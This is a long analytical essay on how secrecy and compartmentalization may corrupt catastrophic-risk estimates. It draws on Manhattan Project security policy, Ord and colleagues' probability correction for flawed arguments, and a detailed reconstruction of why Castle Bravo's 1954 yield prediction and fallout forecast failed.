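# Secrecy and Compartmentalization as Sources of Error in Catastrophic-Risk Assessment

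## How can secrecy make a risk estimate wrong?

Governments ran some of the most dangerous technical projects of the past century in secret. The people in charge had to judge how likely their own work was to end in disaster. They had to decide, for example, how far the fallout from a nuclear test would drift or whether a plant was safe to run, and few other people could check those judgments. Scientists have complained since the 1940s that secrecy makes science worse. If they are right, it may also make risk estimates worse, in the work where a bad estimate does the most harm. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons programs, because governments have since opened some of the records. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where companies build powerful models and use them internally before outsiders see them.

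### Who may know, and who may check

A *closed program* is a project whose data, methods and risk estimates are available only to people it has authorized. A weapons laboratory is one, and a company can be one if it binds its staff to secrecy by contract. Governments can go further through *classification*, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance. An engineer who shows a test report stamped "Secret" to a friend without a clearance may be committing a crime.

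Under the *need-to-know* rule, a person with a security clearance also needs a work-related reason to see secret information. ACHRE, the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes a 1995 presidential order that required an official finding that the person is eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. The official history *Manhattan District History Project Y The Los Alamos Project Vol. I* describes a June 1943 agreement at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Under it, only three members of the laboratory were allowed to know when other sites expected to produce bomb material in quantity, although their colleagues also had clearances.

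*Compartmentalization* applies the same idea to a whole project, dividing it so that each person learns only what managers think their task requires. Each of a plant's builders, for instance, may see only one piece of the blueprints.

These restrictions determine who can criticize a risk estimate. In *closed review*, the critics already belong to the project, as when the division heads at Los Alamos met to hear each other's latest calculations. *Cleared review* brings in outsiders on condition of secrecy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was a reviewer of this kind at Los Alamos from December 1943, visiting as a consultant under the name Nicholas Baker. He found that the staff, busy with small production problems, had neglected the study of fission itself, and his interest led to new experiments. In *open review*, anyone competent can use the published argument and data to criticize the estimate,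 as when two outsiders found a gap in a particle collider's safety case in 2005.

### Groves's compartments and Oppenheimer's colloquium

Later government security programs took many of their standard features from the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its commander from September 1942, Army engineer General Leslie Groves, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how he applied it. Workers received only the information their jobs required. Managers organized employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss the work of others. Suppliers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. At one plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

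Groves allowed laboratories to exchange information with each other only on written terms. His June 1943 agreement on exchanges between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory, which worked on reactors and plutonium chemistry, named the people who could communicate and listed what they could and could not discuss.

Many of the scientists hated the system. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, but people had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was a determined critic of the policy, and his figure is a guess. He was also describing delay, not misjudged danger. James Franck, another physicist, conceded in 1945 that the officers had had to be unrelenting, though he thought the policy had wasted a great deal of talent and time. Groves, by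 contrast, believed that compartments made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting".

In *J. Robert Oppenheimer's Interview*, recorded in 1965, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the former director of Los Alamos recalled that in 1942 the atomic bomb project suffered from a "terrible lack of communication" and "misconceived ideas of secrecy". He told Groves over lunch that the work would never progress properly without a place where people could talk freely about what they knew and did not know. At Los Alamos, which became that place, Oppenheimer accepted the fences, guards and isolation in exchange for keeping talk inside the laboratory fairly free.

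The best-known form of open discussion at Los Alamos was a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer answered that they were good for morale. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, they agreed to admit only the scientific staff, which excluded technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules or of engineering details at the other sites, although Los Alamos needed both.

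According to the official history, the colloquium was meant to give regular attendees a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems, even though it was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds and seemed to be the laboratory's greatest security hazard. Speakers sometimes left out the numbers. Oppenheimer let the laboratory's scientists share information more freely while still keeping it secret from outsiders, which shows that work can stay classified without being strictly compartmentalized. This isn't evidence that the colloquium caught dangerous mistakes, and Oppenheimer claimed less than that for it.

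### Wrong, hidden or accepted

Critics of secret programs often conflate three situations: the program misjudged the risk, judged it correctly but hid it, or knew the risk and went ahead.

The American hydrogen-bomb test Castle Bravo released far more energy in 1954 than its designers had predicted, and even insiders had believed the mistaken estimate.

Concealing a known hazard differs from misjudging it, and the difference shows in the files. In September 1947 the acting medical adviser of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project, proposed rules under which officials would classify documents about "known medical or public health hazards". ACHRE also found that in April 1949 the agency's public-relations and insurance officials were still reviewing medical research reports before release. Such concealment may have wronged workers and the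 public, but the people responsible had not misjudged the hazards.

Whether or not Groves was wise to accept the risk of keeping Oppenheimer in 1943, secrecy had not kept the relevant facts from him. An Army counterintelligence officer concluded that year that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and suggested replacing him as one option. Groves knew the record, judged Oppenheimer essential, and ordered his clearance "without delay".

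Only mistaken estimates bear on whether secrecy causes error. What insiders wrote to each other at the time can help distinguish mistakes from risks that were knowingly concealed or accepted, since a private memo with the right answer suggests concealment or acceptance. But concealment also causes a mistake when it keeps information from the person making the next estimate.

### What a flawed argument does to a small probability

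Suppose a program's experts report that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take that number at face value, however good the experts. What the experts have worked out is the chance of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. The chance that a reader actually cares about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

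Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X) is the overall probability of catastrophe. P(X | A) is its probability if the argument is sound, which is the report's figure of one in a billion. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(not A) is the probability that it has a serious flaw. P(X | not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

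Ord and colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first half of the formula is then one in a billion times 0.999, or about one in a billion. The second half is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible, because it has shown only that P(X | A) is zero.

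Ord and colleagues use a 2007 study of retracted biomedical papers to judge whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. The study, by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Retraction is a crude measure of error, and error may be less common in harder sciences such as physics. But if the model is roughly right, most flaws that would justify retraction go undiscovered in papers with few readers, and classified reports have very few readers.

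The least certain number is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is usually the hardest term to estimate. A bad argument for safety does not make a thing dangerous, so this chance could be small. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the corrected total would be about two in a billion, only twice the experts' figure. Ord and colleagues also address the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that where no plausible mechanism for disaster exists, *not* dropping the pencil looks just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

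The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. If the experts had said one in ten, the same assumptions would have changed their answer from 10% to 9.99%. Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate, but here it raises the estimate because almost any fallback value is higher than one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues call the general problem argument failure and divide it into faults in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory is the background science. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at this level because he reasoned from the planet's heat before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies some of it. A model applies a theory to one problem and leaves some details out. Someone working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can rely on Newton's theory of gravity and still go wrong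 by ignoring the pull of the other planets. Calculations can go wrong because, for example, units get mixed up or software has bugs. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a contractor's program used imperial units where NASA's software required metric.

The probability that the whole argument is sound is then the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct, so a low value for any of the three lowers the result. Secrecy probably does the least harm to the theory, since physicists with and without clearance have read the same textbooks. It can do more harm to the model and the calculation, which outsiders cannot see.

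### Four routes from secrecy to error

If secrecy makes risk estimates worse, it should do so by raising P(not A). It could do that by four routes.

Secrecy can keep relevant data from the person making the estimate. In the summer of 1943, Los Alamos had to plan its work around deliveries from other sites, but the delivery estimates it received were vague, incomplete and contradictory. The laboratory's Governing Board said that scheduling on such information was impossible. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the production plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until November. This problem concerned scheduling, not catastrophic risk, and the board knew what information it lacked. An assessor who does not know that a relevant measurement exists is worse off, because the estimate will look complete.

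Other errors survive because nobody asks the right expert. Los Alamos had hired mainly nuclear physicists, who had little experience with the physics of fluids, and according to the official history, their work on explosions was "too formal and mathematical". Sir Geoffrey Taylor, a British consultant, supplied much of the physical intuition they lacked. The laboratory got his help because the British and American governments had agreed to cooperate and somebody had thought to bring him in. When work is published openly, someone whom no project manager would have invited may spot the flaw.

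People with access may also keep quiet or leave. A rule against discussing other teams' work makes criticism of that work a breach of security. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, quit Los Alamos after about a month. He said the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". When the most irritated members leave a secret project, it loses some of its likeliest critics, and they may not publish their criticism later.

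Finally, secrecy can weaken the checks on an estimate. A closed program may check its estimates several times and still gain little if every checker starts from the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues think that independent replication is the most effective remedy for most argument failures, and the independence is what matters most. Oppenheimer recalled that for a year Chicago and Los Alamos got different densities for plutonium. The disagreement was a nuisance, but if only one laboratory had been measuring, nothing would have shown that the number was in doubt.

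An example with invented numbers shows the value of independent review. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and that their authors fix every flaw a reviewer finds. Any single reviewer catches 60 of the 100 and misses 40. A second reviewer, equally good and fully independent, catches 60% of those 40, which leaves 16.

Now suppose instead that 25 of the 100 flaws sit in an assumption that both reviewers take for granted. Neither will ever find those. Each finds 80% of the other 75, which is again 60, so judged one at a time these reviewers are exactly as good as the independent pair. Together they leave 3 of the visible flaws and all 25 of the invisible ones, 28 in total. Further reviewers of each sort widen the gap:

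| Number of reviewers | Flaws left, independent reviewers | Flaws left, reviewers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 |

The shared blind spot is a modest handicap with two reviewers, but with five it accounts for nearly all the remaining chance of a missed error, and a sixth reviewer with the same blind spot would add very little. Five independent reviews reduce P(not A) from 10% to about 0.1%, while five that share the blind spot reduce it only to 2.5%. The middle column is an ideal, because real reviewers are never fully independent, even in open science. It is still unclear how much closer a large group of strangers comes to that ideal than a cleared team does.

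Secrecy need not cause error in any of these four ways. A program can hire widely, circulate its data internally and pay people to attack its conclusions. Ord and colleagues recommend setting a "red team" that tries to demonstrate a danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively, and a closed program can do that too. Evidence is needed to tell whether such measures make up for the absence of outsiders.

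### Compared with what?

When a closed program gets a risk wrong, secrecy isn't necessarily the cause. Kelvin published his estimate of the Earth's age, and it was still wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. No reviewer could have told him about a heat source that had not yet been discovered. Any program that missed something unexpected looks incompetent in hindsight, whether or not it was secret.

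The fair comparison is between the estimate made in secret and the one that open review would have produced at the same date, with the knowledge then available. Nobody can observe that second estimate, so the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence is strong when the missing fact was already known in another compartment or published in a journal, but weak when only the accident revealed it. It is also strong when outsiders later reached a different answer from the same data, using methods that existed at the time. The comparison must also allow for the possibility that open review would not have happened, since publishing an argument does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it or that the program's staff would have acted on it. Castle Bravo's excess energy therefore counts against secrecy only if physicists outside the program, given the designers' data before the test, would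 have foreseen it.

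## Why was the yield of Castle Bravo underestimated?

At 6:45 on the morning of 1 March 1954, an American military and scientific task force set off an experimental hydrogen device on an artificial islet at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. The shot, code-named Bravo, was the first in a test series called Operation Castle and remains the largest explosion the United States has set off. It left a mile-wide crater in the reef, and within hours fallout was falling on inhabited islands that the forecasters had thought safe.

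Published figures for the expected yield vary. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives 6 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, now gives 6 to 7. *Castle Bravo* (2014), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, gives 5 to 6, and Ord and colleagues give 4 to 8.

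The oldest of these sources, Joint Task Force Seven's *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), gives the lowest figure. General Percy Clarkson, the task force's commander, and Alvin Graves of Los Alamos, its scientific director, signed this memorandum for the record six weeks after the shot. It gives the most probable predicted yield as 3 to 5 megatons and the upper limit as about 8. By their reckoning, Bravo released three times the most probable yield and twice the upper limit. The sources probably differ partly because later writers sometimes quoted a best guess and sometimes the top of a range. Even the highest figure is too low by a factor of nearly two.

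The designers were working quickly on a new kind of device. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, and the president had ordered Los Alamos to produce, as soon as possible, a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) explains that the Bravo device was an experiment to collect basic data and not yet a weapon. It carried more instruments than any other shot in the series.

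The task force had only one earlier hydrogen explosion in the megaton range to go by, a 1952 test called Ivy Mike. Los Alamos had predicted 10 megatons for Mike, with an outside possibility of 50, and Mike produced 10.4. The laboratory was working under much the same secrecy sixteen months later, when it badly underestimated Bravo.

### The lithium-7 story

The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the lithium in the fuel. Lithium occurs in nature as two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. In this account, the designers counted on lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and treated lithium-7 as inert, but the lithium-7 added a great deal of energy.

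The story appears in reputable sources. Richard Rhodes tells it in *Dark Sun*, his history of the hydrogen bomb, quoting Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos scientist who was at the Pacific test site in February 1954 and later directed the laboratory. Bruce Tarter repeats it in *The American Lab*, an insider's history of Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Internal Los Alamos documents contain it too. Brookings also blames an unexpectedly large contribution from the fuel but does not name the isotope.

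Ord and colleagues go further than most in writing that lithium-7 supplied the bulk of the energy. They class Bravo as a model failure and find it striking because it happened in a hard science, in a very serious experiment, to people who knew the stakes were high.

This explanation is probably wrong. It is attractive to anyone who suspects secrecy of causing errors, since it involves one definite missing fact that someone new to the problem might have supplied.

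In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Los Alamos scientists Bates and Chadwick (2024) call the lithium-7 explanation false. Calculations with the laboratory's present-day computer codes show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted what they call the "folklore", they asked Livermore for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results there using Livermore's own codes on the same problem. Bates and Chadwick agree that the physicists of the early 1950s handled lithium-7 very crudely, but they deny that this made the prediction too low by a factor of two.

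They do not claim to know what caused the underestimate. They speculate that the pre-test calculations had other weaknesses, perhaps in how they described the behavior of materials under extreme conditions. Work on hydrogen weapons moved so quickly in the mid-1950s that few surviving documents explain how anyone resolved the discrepancy, and the reason may never be fully understood. Ten years earlier, the National Security Archive had written that the cause of the miscalculation "remains classified", which suggests that a classified explanation exists, but there may not be one.

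### A correction that outsiders cannot check

Anyone can read the 2024 paper, but the calculations behind it are not public. Bates and Chadwick give no figure for lithium-7's share of the energy and do not describe how their codes represent the device. For the calculations, they cite a Los Alamos report, LA-CP-24-10255, dated 28 March 2024, twelve days after the journal received their manuscript. No public copy of that report appears to exist, and no one seems to have published a challenge to the finding or taken it further. Outsiders can't check the correction, so they have to decide how far to trust the two laboratories.

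The Livermore result deserves some weight, because a second team using its own codes would probably have exposed a simple programming mistake. But the two teams may share errors that neither would notice, and nobody outside can tell how large those errors are. A wrong description of the device could have misled both teams, and their codes may also rely on some of the same nuclear data.

However, it is hard to see what Los Alamos gains from the correction. The laboratory gives up a convenient excuse and admits that it doesn't know why its most famous prediction failed. Bates and Chadwick are probably right, and at the very least the lithium-7 explanation can no longer be treated as established fact in an argument about secrecy.

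The story also lasted for decades among people who had clearances. They could have tested it, at least once their codes were good enough, yet a former director of Los Alamos repeated it, and it appeared in the laboratory's own documents. Secrecy left outsiders no way to test the mistaken story, and insiders apparently saw little reason to reopen a question that everybody thought was settled.

Ord and colleagues relied on the accepted history in 2008, and they warned readers that their own paper might contain errors. Their general argument holds without the example's details, because Los Alamos still made its prediction from a flawed model or a flawed calculation, though it is no longer clear which.

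### The maximum that Los Alamos had calculated

Insiders may have been less surprised by the yield than the familiar story suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, went through the task force's records and concluded that 15 megatons was "not a total surprise". The designers had calculated a maximum possible yield of about that size. On 18 February 1954, eleven days before the shot, they sent it by radiotelegram to Graves and to William Ogle, who commanded the task force's scientific group. They described this maximum as one "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations" and gave a substantially lower figure as the most probable yield.

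The task force's rule was to assume the maximum possible yield for measures to protect people and the most probable yield for measures to protect equipment. In December 1953, before the telegram arrived and while he was still pressing the designers for an official statement, Ogle gave instructions to base the distances for aircraft and other personnel safety measures on his own idea of the upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

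This seems to conflict with the memorandum of April 1954, in which Graves, who had received the February telegram, put the upper limit at about 8 megatons. The documents could both be accurate if the memorandum's "probable upper limit" meant the top of the range that the designers thought likely, and the telegram gave the most that they thought physically possible. That reading fits the telegram's wording, but it is a guess.

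Both accounts may be biased. Clarkson and Graves were explaining an accident they had been responsible for, and a yield far beyond every limit was a convenient explanation. Kunkle and Ristvet wrote for a government agency and set out to correct legends, several of which make the task force look reckless. The telegram has an advantage over both accounts because Los Alamos sent it before anyone knew the result. If Kunkle and Ristvet report it correctly, the designers' best estimate was far too low, but their upper bound was about right.

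In judging a catastrophic risk, the upper bound usually matters more than the forecast. Planners can keep ships far enough away if they have a limit that the yield will not exceed and use it, even without an exact forecast. The Bravo program therefore looks less blind to the danger than its reputation suggests, but also less successful than the telegram alone would imply, because a correct upper bound protects people only in the plans that use it.

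### The other Castle shots

Bravo was one of six explosions in the series, and they ran under the same secrecy within about ten weeks. Kunkle and Ristvet list the yields:

| Shot | Actual yield (megatons) |
|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 |
| Romeo | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 |
| Union | 6.9 |
| Yankee | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.69 |

Their table lists each device's actual yield but not the yield its designers predicted, so it cannot show how often the predictions failed or by how much. One failure is clear even without those figures. The National Security Archive describes Koon, a Livermore device fired about five weeks after Bravo, as a fizzle, meaning a nuclear explosion that falls far short of its intended yield. Koon is much less well known than Bravo, partly because it did little harm. The Department of Energy also cut all coverage of Koon from the released version of the task force's official film, on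 security grounds. The Archive requested a new review and later appealed, but neither produced any more detail.

Two laboratories thus mispredicted yields in opposite directions in the same spring. If secrecy had mainly encouraged people to play down danger, their yield estimates would tend to be too low, but Koon's designers overestimated its yield. The two errors fit a simpler explanation, that physicists with little experience of such devices could not yet predict their yields well. Two shots are far too few to settle the matter, though, and poor criticism could also produce errors in both directions.

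The test results led the task force to cancel two planned shots. Bravo's success made another Los Alamos design obsolete, and Graves and Ogle cancelled its test although the device was already assembled at the test site. It might have had the highest yield of any American test, and they saw too little reason to fire it. After Koon, the task force cancelled the test of a second device because the results showed it would not work as intended. In both cases, the program learned what its calculations had missed only after the explosions.

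### What could a reviewer have caught?

Open review of a hydrogen bomb was not a real possibility in 1954. The Eisenhower administration wanted to keep even the words "hydrogen" and "thermonuclear" out of public discussion, and the public knew only that tests would take place in the Pacific that year. The realistic alternative was review by people with security clearances, and whether that would have helped depends on what caused the error.

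If the lithium-7 story is true after all, the missing fact was close at hand. On the day of the test, the *Physical Review*, an open journal, published one of the first measurements of the lithium-7 reaction, by the Los Alamos physicist G. M. Frye. Frye had measured only part of the effect, and his figure was about a seventh of the modern value for the whole. But Bates and Chadwick say that physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew about the nucleus, and cite a 1952 review article.

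By July 1954, Los Alamos had an estimate of the lithium-7 cross section very close to today's. Thomas (1954), in *Determination of the 14-MeV Li7(n,n'a)T Cross Section*, derived it mostly from existing measurements. So a nuclear physicist who had seen the design could have asked, months before the test, whether lithium-7 was inert, and could probably have shown that it was not. However, Los Alamos took up the question again only after Castle had begun, so hindsight may make the mistake look easier to spot than it was.

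An outsider without a clearance could not have helped, because he could have known everything in print about lithium-7 without knowing that the yield of a bomb might depend on it. The designers knew what was in the device, and the relevant measurement came from their own laboratory. Bates and Chadwick do not say whether the designers had seen Frye's result before it was published. If they had not, two groups at Los Alamos had failed to talk to each other, which can happen because of compartmentalization or because people are busy.

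Secrecy also does not explain very well why the measurement came so late. American physicists published wartime Los Alamos data on lithium in an open compilation as early as 1947, so the government did not treat the whole subject as secret. Interest in how both isotopes behave at the relevant energies picked up only in 1953, which Bates and Chadwick attribute partly to a shortage of suitable neutron sources. Universities without such equipment could not have made the measurement sooner even if they had known the bomb's design.

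After the test, classification did keep the better number from outsiders. Frye's partial figure was published in the journal. The better number was in a restricted report by Thomas, which Los Alamos issued in 45 numbered copies. A physicist outside the program who tried later that year to work out from the journals what had happened at Bikini would have started from a value several times too small.

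If the 2024 correction is right, a reviewer who caught the mistake about lithium-7 would have been correct about the nuclear physics but would hardly have changed the predicted yield. The main flaw was elsewhere in the calculations, and finding it might have required data on materials that nobody had in 1954. The obvious precaution was a separate calculation by another team. Livermore was the natural choice, but it could not predict the yield of its own device that April. Until the flaw is identified, nobody can say whether the methods of the time would have exposed it, so the yield error is weak evidence for either side of the argument about secrecy.

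Judging from the records that Kunkle and Ristvet used, a reviewer could have been useful without finding the flaw, by asking how far off the prediction might be. The task force's own scientists, whose colleagues would be flying near the explosion, did raise this question from inside the program, and according to Kunkle and Ristvet the answer they got was about right. Yet the memorandum of April 1954 lists 8 megatons as the upper limit among the factors that the planners had considered before the shot. A reviewer who had read the February telegram could have asked the fallout forecasters which maximum they were using.

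## Why did the Castle Bravo fallout forecast fail?

The fallout forecast would probably have failed even with a better prediction of the yield. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the forecasters misjudged the cloud itself, and that fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even if Bravo had released only the energy its designers expected. Outsiders could have helped more with the fallout forecast than with the yield prediction, because the way dust falls through air was never a weapons secret. However, the task force's reports on earlier tests were routinely classified.

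### How the forecasters cleared the atolls

The task force prepared two maps before each shot. One showed the radiological exclusion area (RADEX), which ships and aircraft had to avoid. The other, the fallout plot, showed the wider region where a person who stayed put might eventually receive a large dose, usually 50 roentgens or more. The roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure. The task force normally limited its own personnel to 3.9 roentgens for the whole operation.

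To draw either map, the forecasters had to know where the debris would start, how fast it would fall and which winds it would meet. Over Bikini, trade winds usually blow from the east up to about 8,000 feet, westerly winds blow from there to about 60,000 feet, where the stratosphere begins, and easterly winds blow above that. Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik all lie east of Bikini, so the danger came from debris falling through the westerly winds.

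Air in the stratosphere hardly mixes with the air below. After the volcano Krakatoa erupted in 1883, fine dust stayed in the stratosphere for months and circled the Earth at least twice. The forecasters expected Bravo's cloud to rise almost 100,000 feet, and they assumed that debris in its upper part would stay aloft in the same way until it had thinned out and lost most of its radioactivity. They therefore left the top of the cloud out of the calculation and modeled the fallout source as a cylinder 15 miles across, reaching from the test site up to the base of the stratosphere.

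The forecasters knew how little data they had, so they added three safety margins. They assumed that significant fallout would last 12 hours, although based on experience they expected 6. They counted particles down to 70 micrometers across, about the width of a human hair, instead of the 100 used in earlier studies, which doubled the exclusion area. They also assumed that the debris would spread 15 degrees to either side of its path instead of 10.

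None of these margins allowed for the possibility that the assumption about the stratosphere was wrong. The forecasters assumed that debris normally fell 5,000 feet an hour, so debris from 60,000 feet would take 12 hours to reach the ground, which is when they stopped counting. At Rongelap's distance, the extra five degrees moved the edge of the danger area outward by about ten miles, whereas allowing for the true width of the cloud would have moved it by about 40.

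At the midnight briefing before the shot, the forecasters expected light and variable winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet. As a precaution, they plotted a 10-knot wind from the west, which would carry debris toward Rongelap and Rongerik. They still considered the atolls safe because debris moving that slowly would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive. Rongelap Island lay about 40 miles outside the exclusion area. The outlook for Bikini was worse, so the commanders moved their smaller and slower ships from 30 miles away to 50.

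### Two days of fallout

Dust began to fall on Rongelap at about ten in the morning, a little more than three hours after the explosion. Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher, remembered dismissing his classes at 11:30 and going outside with the students into falling powder that gradually turned the leaves white. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns on his own initiative. The Americans had told Rongelap's leaders in February that tests were coming, but nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout.

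On Rongerik, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station with an automatic radiation recorder. It registered fallout at 1:18 p.m. and was off its scale by 2:50. None of the men had been trained in radiation safety, and one sergeant called the instrument "one screwy recorder". Their message reached the right man on the command ship at about 4 p.m. The staff suspected that the recorder was faulty, because a search plane that should have been near Rongerik had just reported clean air. They learned several days later that the plane had never flown there.

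Another plane found contamination near Rongerik that evening. At 8 p.m. the commanders asked for surveys of the inhabited islands, but the requests sat in the ship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by 9 p.m. the commanders had enough information to conclude that Rongerik, and by inference Rongelap, would need to be evacuated.

The next morning Captain Louis Chrestensen, a radiation monitor sent to check on Rongerik, started evacuating it without waiting for orders. Monitors who landed on Rongelap that evening measured 1.4 roentgens an hour in the village, enough to exceed the task force's limit in under three hours. They told people to wash and stay indoors. A destroyer and a seaplane evacuated the islanders on the morning of 3 March, two days after the dust began to fall.

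| Place | People | Left the area | Estimated dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik | 28 American servicemen | 2 March | 78 |
| Rongelap | 64 islanders | 3 March | 130 |
| Ailinginae | 18 islanders on a fishing trip | 3 March | 80 |
| Utirik | 154 islanders | 4 March | 17 |
| Ailuk | about 400 islanders | not evacuated | 13 |
| *Lucky Dragon* | 23 Japanese fishermen | in port 14 March | 290 |

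The island figures come from Kunkle and Ristvet, and the boat figure comes from the National Security Archive. The island doses exclude radiation from fallout that people swallowed or breathed in, and the Ailuk figure is a projected lifetime total. Many of the Rongelap evacuees were nauseous, and over the following weeks they developed skin burns, hair loss and low blood counts.

The commanders left the people of Ailuk where they were because they expected no illness there. They projected a lifetime dose of nearly 20 roentgens, about five times the normal limit for their own personnel. Two more destroyers were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that evacuation would have cut the dose by a factor of three. They also point out that evacuation was dangerous, because at Utirik the surf nearly overturned two rafts full of people.

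The *Lucky Dragon* (*Daigo Fukuryu Maru*), a Japanese tuna boat, was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion. It was outside the official Danger Area, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive and about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Officials had drawn this zone to stop other countries from learning the yields, and it had little to do with radiation. The task force searched the sector where it expected fallout, but its radar did not detect the boat. It learned of the boat from press reports on 16 March. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, and whether radiation contributed is still disputed.

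Participants also disagree about the delay on the islands. Merril Eisenbud directed the Atomic Energy Commission laboratory that monitored fallout outside the Danger Area. In a 1994 statement to a House committee, he wrote that the task force had ignored the first warning from Rongerik and had not permitted a flight to confirm it. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the staff doubted the warning but did not ignore it, and put off the flight for about four hours so that the plane would not pass through the cloud. An early plan called for recording the discussions in the radiation safety office, which might have settled the matter, but the final report contains no transcripts. Kunkle and Ristvet think the task force may have dropped the requirement, or may have left the recordings out because they reflected badly on the command.

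### A cloud a hundred miles wide

Bravo's cloud stopped rising after about five minutes, at more than 115,000 feet. Five minutes later its top was 75 miles across, and it grew to about 100 miles. The debris that reached the atolls fell from this upper cloud, but the forecast had assumed it would fall from a 15-mile cylinder.

The fallout also fell much faster than the forecasters had assumed. The device stood on a reef, because its many instruments needed solid ground, and the fireball carried up about ten million tons of pulverized coral. Coarse grains don't stay in the stratosphere for months, as fine dust may, and some of the grains that fell on Rongelap measured 500 micrometers. If the first dust to land there started at 60,000 feet, it fell at roughly 18,000 feet an hour, more than three times the assumed rate.

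The task force's radiation staff reached this explanation within a week, and later measurements support it. After Yankee, a shot of similar size in May, survey ships sampled the open ocean and found a broad fallout pattern like the one Navy scientists had reconstructed for Bravo. During tests in 1956, aircraft flew through the clouds of large surface explosions and measured dose rates five to ten times higher in the head than in the stem.

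Lieutenant Colonel N. M. Lulejian of the Air Force thought the mistake was simpler. He wrote that scaling up the fallout from a small surface explosion in Nevada would have shown that the atolls were in danger, and that nobody would then have fired the shot. However, Navy scientists had made such a calculation months earlier, and it put the inhabited atolls well clear of the fallout. *Fallout Forecasting*, a Los Alamos history (Kennedy 1986), adds that the task force had tentatively used Lulejian's own method to forecast how intense Bravo's fallout would be.

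Kennedy blames a combination of the lack of fallout data from earlier large explosions, the unexpectedly high yield, and winds that differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees. Kunkle and Ristvet accept that the yield made matters worse but deny that it was decisive. They compare Bravo with Union, a 7-megaton shot in the same series, whose cloud rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. A cloud of that size would still have dropped debris on Rongelap.

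It is less clear how much fallout Bravo would have dropped on the atolls at its expected yield. In the dose table that Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce, Union added 3.4 roentgens at Rongelap, compared with 180 from Bravo. The two shots are hard to compare because the winds were different and Union's device was on a barge in deep water, so its cloud carried less coral. The table supports the claim that fallout would have reached the atolls at the expected yield, but it does not show that the islanders would have become as ill.

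### Did the commanders know?

Kunkle and Ristvet, whose institutions had a stake in the test's reputation, wrote partly to answer critics such as Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini. Weisgall told the House committee in 1994 that the winds at 20,000 feet had been blowing toward Rongelap, and that the commanders showed they knew there was a problem when they moved their ships. Kunkle and Ristvet call the idea that the commanders knowingly exposed thousands of people "insulting nonsense".

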